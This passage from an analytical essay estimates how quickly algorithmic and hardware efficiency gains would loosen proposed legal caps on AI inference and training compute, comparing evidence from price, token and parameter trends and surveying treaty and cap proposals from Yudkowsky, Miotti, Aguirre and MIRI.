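The number of parameters used per token gives a rough estimate of the change in operations. The best of these models in 2023, Mixtral-8x7B, used about 12.9 billion. The best in 2025, gpt-oss-120b, uses 5.1 billion, so each token takes about 2.5 times fewer operations. But gpt-oss-120b reasons before it answers. If it writes more than 2.5 times as many tokens per query as Mixtral did, it performs more operations per query, though with far better results.

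Batching can change energy use more than a change of model does. In the same study, serving 64 requests at once on data-centre chips gave 11 to 20 times as much success per joule as serving one at a time, with about the same arithmetic per token. Yang and Armour kept differences in batching from distorting their comparison by keeping every chip's request queue full. The same model then used between 0.5 and 2.2 times as much energy on other chips as on a reference chip, but the ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.99). A regulator could therefore compare models on one type of chip, at a fixed precision, and expect the ranking to hold on other types.

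### Counting tokens and parameters

Researchers have usually tracked tokens per task and active parameters separately. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the smallest token budget at which a model's success rate passes 5%. On every benchmark, newer models tended to need fewer tokens to reach that rate. The rank correlations between this budget and release date ran from −0.33 to −0.47, so the newer of two randomly chosen models needed fewer tokens about 67% to 73% of the time, ignoring ties.

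A correlation gives the direction of the change but not its speed, and token counts alone can mislead. Yang and Armour found that ranking configurations by token count put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Two models that wrote almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use. Converting tokens into operations requires the number of active parameters, which developers of closed models rarely publish.

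For open models, Gundlach and colleagues consider the minimum number of active parameters needed to reach a given score a stricter measure of operations than price. They found that this number fell at very different rates for strong and weak models. In Li's example, a 7-billion-parameter model matches a 70-billion-parameter model from three years earlier. If both write answers of similar length, the operations needed per answer fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

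Training research offers a rough cross-check. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. If a yearly gain shrinks the model and its training data by the same factor, operations per token fall by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2, with an interval of 1.4 to 7.1.

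### The loosening rate under each meter

The best estimate is that efficiency gains loosen a cap on rated throughput by a factor of about 3 a year. This is slightly below the 3.2 for open models because the selection of best-value models and the recent fall in hardware costs both point to a lower figure. Assuming the faster hardware trend and a shrinking markup, the factor could be about 2 a year.

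Roodman's broader estimate, a 13-fold yearly fall in cost, supports a higher upper limit. Dividing it by 1.49 for hardware and by the GPQA Diamond ratio of 1.15 for competition leaves about 7.6. Using the AIME ratio of 2.5 for competition instead leaves 3.5.

For a cap on performed operations, the gains from precision and serving software must also be excluded from the price fall. That leaves a factor of about 2, close to Li's example. The factor could be as high as 5 if Roodman's estimate is more accurate. The statistical intervals don't quite rule out a factor near 1, but that would be hard to reconcile with how much the models that reach a given score have shrunk.

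| What the law limits | Best estimate per year | Plausible range per year | Loosening after five years at the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed operations | 2 | 1.5 to 5 | 32-fold |
| Rated throughput, using 16-bit ratings | 3 | 2 to 8 | About 240-fold |

These ranges are judgements based on several imperfect measures, not confidence intervals. They apply to the most efficient models on benchmarks with clear answers, and the rate varies with the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A regulator most concerned about the strongest abilities should therefore plan for the upper part of the range.

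## Why chat, narrow tasks and long agent tasks gain at different rates

Gundlach and colleagues found that prices on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year in the highest score band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. These figures come from one set of questions over one 19-month period. Suppose a task needs 30 times the compute an operator can lawfully use on it. The task becomes possible in about a year if that requirement falls 31-fold a year, but only after more than six years if it falls 1.7-fold a year.

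Part of the gap probably reflects how recently models reached each score. High scores tend to be newer, and Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, the 31-fold figure probably overstates how fast operations per task fell. But Gundlach and colleagues found that prices also fell faster at higher scores among open models, where markups should matter less. They suggest that stronger models may have gained more from distillation and mixtures of experts.

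Rates also differ by subject. Roodman and Bye put the yearly fall at 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the cost of a given score halved every 1.0 to 2.4 months, depending on how the analyst fits the trend line. Even the slower rate amounts to a 30-fold fall per year, though the data cover only about a year.

The evidence is much weaker for repairing faults in real software. The 4.7-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues estimated on SWE-bench Verified is so uncertain that there may have been no progress at all. Their lower estimate from all 21 data points, 1.6-fold, has an interval of 0.4 to 6.9. Text that models store and reread makes up a significant part of the cost on this test, but Gundlach and colleagues had only current prices for it, so their figures assume that those prices never changed.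 Tests designed to measure economically valuable work have even less data. Zhu had scores for only eleven models on GDPval and twelve on the Remote Labor Index.

All these tests measure general language models. A system built for one job may gain differently, because the size of its output is often fixed. An image classifier returns one label per picture, so its developer can't save compute by shortening the answer. The 2.5-fold yearly trend that Aguirre cites is for training such classifiers, not running them. In one measured case of inference, new serving software hardly changed the operations per token of the audio model Bagpiper, but a single software change is too little to establish a yearly trend.

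### Tokens per task

Some tasks have a minimum output length, as the AI safety group Redwood Research points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model that builds a program has to write at least the program, while a model that solves a maths problem with a numerical answer could in principle write only the number, so such problems leave more room for cutting tokens.

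Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

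The figures imply that GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much each, and how far operations fell depends on why. If a larger model explains the whole difference, operations fell about threefold. If OpenAI charged a higher markup for a model of the same size, operations fell about 8.6-fold, as the number of tokens did.

Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. An ordinary chat reply without extended reasoning can't be shortened much, so chat probably gains mostly from smaller models.

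### Repeated reading by agents

Agents use most of their tokens for reading. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, four times each. An average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. Most were input tokens, because the agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step.

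If each step adds the same amount of text, the total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, n:

**tokens read = tokens added per step × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step has a history of 100,000 tokens after 50 steps, but it has sent the model about 2.55 million tokens in total.

Reusing stored attention results removes most of this work. Suppose a coding task involves 4 million tokens and the software has stored results for 95% of them, the share in Reflection AI's recorded sessions. The model then processes only 200,000 tokens. The ratio Bai and colleagues found implies about 3,300 tokens for a typical chat, so the coding task needs about 60 times as much processing as a chat with no reuse, instead of 1,200 times. Introducing reuse therefore loosens a cap up to twentyfold for such agents, though most of that gain comes only once.

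Even with full reuse, attention makes the number of operations grow faster than the number of steps. By Erdil's formula, a 25-step task takes about 5.8×10^15 FLOP on Qwen3-32B and the 50-step task takes about 1.7×10^16, so doubling the steps nearly triples the operations. Sparse attention would bring the increase closer to double.

### Errors and retries

Agents also waste a lot of compute. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same task four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often went back to view and edit the same files. Among the costlier models, about half of all file actions were repeats.

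Models also used more tokens on tasks they couldn't do. On the 100 tasks that every model failed, GPT-5 used up to half a million more tokens per task than on the 230 that every model solved. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. A developer who fixed this would save operations on agent tasks without making the model smaller, but would save few on short chats, which contain little of this waste.

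Errors can also cancel the benefit of a smaller model. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the agent discovers any mistake only at the end and has to start again. Then:

**expected attempts = 1 ÷ p^n**

A model that is 99% reliable per step takes 2.7 attempts on average to complete a 100-step task, while one that is 98% reliable takes 7.5. If the less reliable model performs half as many operations per step, it uses about 1.4 times as many in total. On a one-step task, it would save almost half.

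Real agents notice and repair some mistakes, so the penalty is usually smaller. Reliability gains also help long tasks most. Raising per-step reliability from 98% to 99%, with no extra operations, cuts the compute for the 100-step task by nearly two-thirds but barely changes the compute for a one-step task. Long agent tasks can therefore gain faster than chat when models become more reliable, and more slowly when developers only make models smaller.

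### Larger models on harder tasks

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b gives limited evidence that hard tasks favour larger models. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model has a roughly fivefold advantage per extra token. Each of its tokens takes about 1.4 times as many operations, so its advantage per extra operation is about 3.6-fold. An operator under a cap would still do better to spend spare compute on the larger model for this kind of work.

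The smaller model had the advantage on the agent test tau2-bench, which suggests that agent work doesn't always favour a larger model. But when Ruiloba Portilla compared results on several benchmarks with Epoch AI's difficulty ratings, the larger model tended to have the advantage on the harder benchmarks. He suggests that the smaller model can already solve the easier problems.

Epoch AI also expects that models below some size can't be strong general agents, no matter how developers distil them. It says heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Measured drops in cost may therefore overstate how much cheaper real agent work has become.

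Longer attempts also tend to help more on harder tasks. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave models 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on five tests, 10 to 1,000 times the usual budgets. Scores kept rising well past those usual budgets on FrontierMath, on the command-line tasks in TerminalBench and on the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Gains were weaker on some other tests. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, because they could do harder tasks and did them more reliably.

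The same researchers tested whether several shorter attempts could replace one long one. This worked best on questions that models answer without tools, and worst on tasks where each action changes a lasting environment, such as a software project. Running attempts in parallel raises the compute rate, while extending a single attempt mostly adds time. A rate cap therefore does little to restrict a single agent working on a project for days.

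### Rising costs for the best results

The best available results have become more expensive even as old capabilities have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model of the day on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. They explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a 1% improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

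Some of the progress on benchmarks has come from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, the best scores improved 48% faster than scores at constant cost, compared with only 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may have improved programming and maths without directly raising inference costs. On AIME, a model with a $0.10 budget could match the score that a model with a $1.00 budget had achieved about three months earlier.

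If these differences are real, a fixed compute budget per question would have slowed progress on science questions much more than on maths or programming. But the differences are based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

### The cost of an hour of agent work

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, summarises their ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. It divides the spending needed to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. The human engineers in the chart cost about $120 an hour.

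| Agent | Cost per hour on shorter tasks | Cost per hour near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |

Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He cautions that METR seems to have estimated OpenAI's reasoning model prices from o1's, so the true costs may be several times lower.

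In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29 at list prices. Ord's method gives a much higher figure because of how METR calculates the horizon. A larger budget lets a model finish some tasks of four hours or more, and those successes raise its overall horizon. Ord then divides a budget large enough for the longest tasks by a horizon of only an hour or two.

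Across recent models, successful runs near the time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a human would charge, with no upward trend. That figure may be too low for typical work, because models probably succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. But the share doesn't rise over time even when the calculation includes failed runs. The run records are the better evidence on hourly cost, and they don't support Ord's conclusion that it is rising.

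Even so, the cost per task is rising because agents now do longer tasks. Redwood Research expects inference compute to grow roughly in proportion to task length. In METR's data since 2024, the time horizon has doubled about every three months, even counting only runs that cost less than 1/32 as much as a human. If agents keep costing the same share of a human's pay, the cost of a task at the limit of their ability rises 12 to 16 times each year. The increase that Gundlach and colleagues found has a different cause, because their questions stayed the same while the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

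Epoch AI objects that Ord compared only models that were among the best at release, which leaves out how quickly the same work gets cheaper afterward. If costs fell tenfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's rough range, a job that first cost $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

### Uneven loosening under one cap

A cap may loosen fastest for work that lawmakers aren't trying to limit. Aguirre wants his cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, which would probably involve long, difficult work by many agents. The fastest well-measured falls in cost are for short problems with clear answers, and for scores that models reached recently. For real software work, we can't tell from the data whether the cap is loosening as quickly or hardly at all.

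A regulator who lowered the cap at a single rate could therefore restrict ordinary services while allowing more use of the strongest systems. Suppose the cap falls tenfold a year and operations per task fall as fast as the GPQA Diamond prices did. After two years, an operator could do about 3% as much work in the lowest band as at the start, but nearly ten times as much in the highest.

Aguirre's starting value already allows a large number of agent tasks. At 2×10^11 FLOP per token, the coding task with 200,000 processed tokens takes about 4×10^16 FLOP, not counting attention. A system running at 10^20 FLOP/s could complete about 2,500 such tasks per second. If better reliability cut the operations per task by two-thirds, it could complete about 7,500 per second, even if an ordinary chat still took as many operations as before.

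## Whether efficiency would keep growing under a cap

Every loosening rate measured so far comes from years in which developers could use as much compute as they could afford. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency rose partly because compute was growing, a cap could slow efficiency gains. But a cap would also give researchers a stronger reason to look for ways to save compute, which could speed those gains up.

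Whether efficiency would keep growing depends heavily on what else the law restricts. A limit on inference alone leaves developers free to train ever larger models and distil them into small ones. Aguirre would also limit the total compute behind any output to 10^27 FLOP. According to figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), developers of frontier models used roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP per model in 2025. If that grew fourfold a year, the largest training runs would reach Aguirre's limit 1.7 to 3.3 years later. After that, the best models could improve only through better methods and data.

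### Gains that grow with scale

A new training method saves compute if it reaches the same result with fewer operations. Some methods save the same proportion at every scale, while scale-dependent methods save a larger proportion as the training run grows. For example, a scale-dependent method might halve the compute needed for a small model and cut it a hundredfold for a very large one.

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which kind produced the gains of 2012 to 2023. Their paper is about training, unlike *The Price of Progress*. They first removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard language model design before 2017, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold.

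They then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. To reach an easy target for loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to a typical budget for 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gave these savings:

- the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 352-fold
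- the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, 3.7-fold
- all the scale-independent changes together, 2.6-fold

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a log scale. For very small models, the total gain is below 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data.

Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new invention. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A limit on training compute would end this growth, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

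Limits could also make good ideas harder to recognise, because a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unremarkable in a small test. Epoch AI adds that some techniques, such as training models to reason, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2.

The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but limited. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the headline figures extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than model design. Models also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, according to Epoch AI, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

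A project called nanochat shows how much training efficiency can improve when the training run doesn't grow. It matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes this saving roughly to a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software optimisation and 8 from better data. Software optimisation mostly makes better use of the chips, so methods and data together cut the number of operations about 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess and concerns training rather than inference, but it suggests that efficiency can keep improving at a fixed, small scale, though more slowly than the headline rates. The same essay puts the gains from learning methods alone at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

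### Catching up with a frontier that has stopped

A loosening rate measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match something a model can already do. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the best developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Catching up is usually easier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs.

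Scher's 2025 estimates for training compute show how fast catch-up can be. He combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median, and almost 60-fold a year on average when he weighted the levels by his own judgement. According to Epoch AI, his overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

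One objection was that the lines begin with wastefully trained models, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher removed both, and the weighted mean fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The small number of models per line is a more serious problem. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million times in a year.

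Scher also used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort, so some of the reduction in training compute came from using more compute for inference. In his own test case, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model cost more to run at market prices, because its price per token was about the same and it wrote many more tokens. It may still have performed fewer operations, since it uses about 3 billion parameters per token instead of 72 billion. It would perform more only if its answers were over 24 times as long. Scher's rates are therefore weak evidence of how fast a cap on inference loosens.

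If a limit on training stopped frontier models from improving, smaller models would eventually have little left to catch up on. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the roughly threefold yearly gain in inference efficiency to distillation from ever better large models. Without better models to distill from, developers could still make distilled models smaller and bring them closer to the best existing model, but only up to a point. If they could shrink that model 100-fold in total without losing its abilities, a threefold gain each year would use up the available improvement in a little over four years.

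Roodman and Bye's price data partly fit this picture, because the cost of matching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it and more slowly later. If models stopped reaching new scores, only the slower decline would remain. But shrinking markups probably explain part of the slowdown, so the data don't show how quickly the savings in operations run out.

A law that limits only inference would have a much weaker effect on catch-up. Developers could still train a teacher model too large to run economically under the cap, use it to generate training text, and sell only the student models trained on that text. If the cap also applied to inference inside the company, it would slow down generating this text.

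### How much compute new ideas need

Barnett asked whether researchers could have made past discoveries under a cap. He listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in pretraining, the main stage of training on text. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

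Many of the innovations took little compute. The original Transformer experiments used about 4×10^19 FLOP on eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

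Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various limits. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of them. Capping hardware at eight H100s, about 12,500 times lower than Aguirre's rate cap, would also have allowed about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The requirements are rising, though. The number of operations needed for each new innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none, and the hardware needed grew 2.1-fold. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. That much hardware is 1% of Aguirre's rate cap, and at the same growth rate the median would not reach the cap until about 2034.

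Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at large scale, so the true amounts of compute were higher. They also leave out closed models and everything after pretraining. But researchers under a cap could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones earlier or simply taken longer.

Counting innovations treats them all as equally valuable, but Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain to two, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Researchers could have discovered the Transformer under a very strict cap, but most of its benefit came later, when developers trained much larger models. The error that Chinchilla corrected was harder to find because doing so took many large training runs. A cap on training would therefore probably limit how much developers benefit from new ideas more than it would limit researchers' ability to come up with them.

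### Incentives under a cap

Barnett expects that scarce compute would also shift researchers' effort toward methods that suit smaller systems. A cap on inference would give companies a direct incentive to develop such methods, because a company whose system is at the limit can double its output by halving the operations per task.

A similar issue arises with a different kind of limit. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Others could steal those algorithms, or the company could apply them all at once if the limit ended. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI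 Speed Limit*, reports a related concern from Anthropic that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Under a compute rate cap, companies could use better inference methods immediately, so fewer of them would accumulate unused. Methods that pay off only in training runs above a legal limit would still accumulate. A regulator who saw slow progress while such a limit was in force might wrongly conclude that research had slowed.

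### Research by AI systems

Another reason to doubt that a cap would stop efficiency gains is that AI systems now do part of AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Optimising code is similar to the work that makes inference more efficient.

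Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI doing research with a fixed stock of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research AI gets done per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If capability stalls, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress. As capability grows, the same compute has to cover more tasks, so efficiency has to grow too.

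For efficiency, the test is whether this ratio exceeds 1:

**efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort**

Efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.92, and research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4, a logarithmic rate of 0.86. The ratio of the first logarithmic rate to the second is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research made AI slightly more than twice as efficient. The equivalent ratio for capability is 3.45.

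Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Progress accelerated indefinitely in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

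The model is useful here because it holds compute fixed, but it doesn't quite describe a capped industry. Aguirre's cap applies to each system, and a company could run several. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training, and its efficiency rate comes from years when that compute was growing quickly. If a cap reduced yearly efficiency growth from 2.5-fold to below about 2.4-fold, the ratio would drop below 1, and progress would gradually slow. The effects Gundlach and colleagues describe could easily be that large.

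### The recent fall in pretraining loss

Pachocki also published the pretraining loss (log-perplexity) of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

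This might mean that AI is already speeding up research, but gw (2026) gives a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and put spare compute to use. If so, the fast decline is partly a one-time catch-up, and some of it came from larger training runs, which a limit on training could prevent. Loss figures alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't hold compute constant.

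The earlier part of the curve is flatter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training stages and reasoning. For example, Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

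Developers can make models much more capable without improving pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but at a substantially higher inference cost. Reasoning models usually write far more tokens, which would use up the allowance under a cap on inference, so developers would have to get such gains without the extra tokens.

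### Physical limits

Efficiency gains are unlikely to reach physical limits soon. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could make training about 10^12 times more efficient, with a range from 10^9 to 10^15. It assumes that a human learns over a lifetime with about 10^24 operations and that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude. Better learning material and better algorithms than the brain's would add another four to ten orders of magnitude.

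Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the GPT-6 figure was a projection made well before the model existed. The brain figure is more useful for inference. 10^24 operations over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, is 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the rated speed of one H100. Aguirre's cap is 100,000 times higher. If software ever became as efficient as the brain, one capped system could do the work of 100,000 people thinking at once. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, but even if this one is 100 times too low, the system could still do the work of 1,000 people.

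Better chips make a system running at a cap on operations cheaper and smaller, but they don't loosen the cap. At Forethought's figure of 10^13 operations per joule, a system running at 10^20 FLOP/s draws 10 megawatts. The 200-fold improvement Forethought considers possible with current chip technology would cut this to 50 kilowatts. At its estimate of the theoretical limit for ordinary computing, the system would need about 3 watts.

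### Years until a cap permits 1,000 times as much

If a cap loosens by a constant factor f each year, the time until it permits 1,000 times as much is:

**years = log 1,000 ÷ log f**

| Loosening per year | Years to 1,000-fold | Where a rate of this size comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 26 | Better learning methods alone since 2018, for training |
| 1.7 | 13 | Nanochat, without cheaper hardware or software optimisation, for training |
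| 2 | 10 | Best estimate for a cap on performed operations |
| 3 | 6.3 | Best estimate for a cap on rated throughput |
| 10 | 3 | Epoch AI's best guess for training |
| 30 | 2 | Between Scher's median and weighted mean, for training |

If the law limits only inference, the evidence favours the rows for 2 and 3. Developers could keep training better teacher models, and they would have more reason to cut operations per task. The rows for 10 and 30 describe savings in training compute, some of which came from using more inference. Inference costs have fallen that fast for recently reached abilities, but there is no good evidence that operations per task have fallen that fast for several years in a row. AI-led research could make such rates last. Tadepalli's results leave that possibility open, so a regulator can't safely ignore the row for 10.

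If a strict limit on training applies as well, the rate would probably start near twofold or threefold a year and then decline as developers use up what they can learn from existing models. For example, a cap that loosens threefold a year for four years and 1.3-fold a year after that would permit 81 times as much after four years. Reaching 1,000 times would take almost ten more years, about as long in total as it would at a steady 1.7-fold a year.

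## Caps that fall on a schedule

The obvious way to keep a cap from loosening is to lower it as efficiency improves. People have proposed this since at least 2023, mostly for training compute, but none of the main proposals includes a rate at which the limit should fall.

### Who would lower the limit, and how often

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to cap the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the cap over the following years as training algorithms became more efficient. He gave no figure for the cap and no timetable for lowering it.

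*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first written for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP for training. A Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would set and update the limit, and only MAGIC could exceed it. Member countries would meet at least once a year to discuss changes.

Aguirre's proposal is the only one of the four that also caps inference. The international agency it proposes would agree the limits with its member countries, which would then make the limits legally binding. The agency could lower a limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if, for example, developers could prove their systems were safe. The proposal sets no dates for reviewing the limits.

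The most detailed text is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. A technical body would propose changes to these thresholds, and an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could veto the changes. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same thresholds and procedures.

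The treaty has no general cap on inference. The technical body could restrict the FLOP/s at which chips run, but only to help inspectors tell permitted uses from prohibited ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need to control inference too, and that such controls would be more invasive.

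| Proposal | What it caps | Who changes the limit | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Training | Governments | "Over the coming years", with no timetable |
| Miotti | Training | MAGIC | As needed, with a meeting at least once a year |
| Aguirre | Training and inference | An international agency, in agreement with member countries | As needed |
| Scher and colleagues | Training | A technical body, subject to veto by the US or China | As needed, with a review conference every three years |

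A limit on training restricts what developers can achieve with more inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every half-year he studied. But newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. A regulator who lowered only the training limit would therefore also have to account for gains from inference.

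### The cost of guessing the rate

To put a falling cap into law, legislators have to choose a loosening rate in advance. The cap then follows a simple formula:

**cap in year t = starting cap ÷ (assumed loosening rate)^t**

With a starting cap of 10^20 FLOP/s and an assumed rate of 3, the cap falls to about 4×10^17 after five years. That is equivalent to roughly 400 H100s, compared with 100,000 at the start. If efficiency really improves threefold a year, an operator at the cap can still do the same amount of work. If it improves at some other rate, the error compounds:

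**looseness after t years = (true rate ÷ assumed rate)^t**

The cap has become too loose if the result is above 1 and too tight if it is below 1. If the true rate is 5, the cap is about 13 times too loose after five years, and an operator who could complete 50,000 tasks per second at the start could complete about 640,000. If the true rate is 2, the cap is about 7.6 times too tight after five years, and the same operator could complete about 6,600.

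| Years | Cap, cut threefold a year | If the true rate is 5 | If the true rate is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3×10^19 FLOP/s | 1.7 times too loose | 1.5 times too tight |
| 3 | 3.7×10^18 FLOP/s | 4.6 times too loose | 3.4 times too tight |
| 5 | 4.1×10^17 FLOP/s | 13 times too loose | 7.6 times too tight |
| 10 | 1.7×10^15 FLOP/s | 165 times too loose | 58 times too tight |

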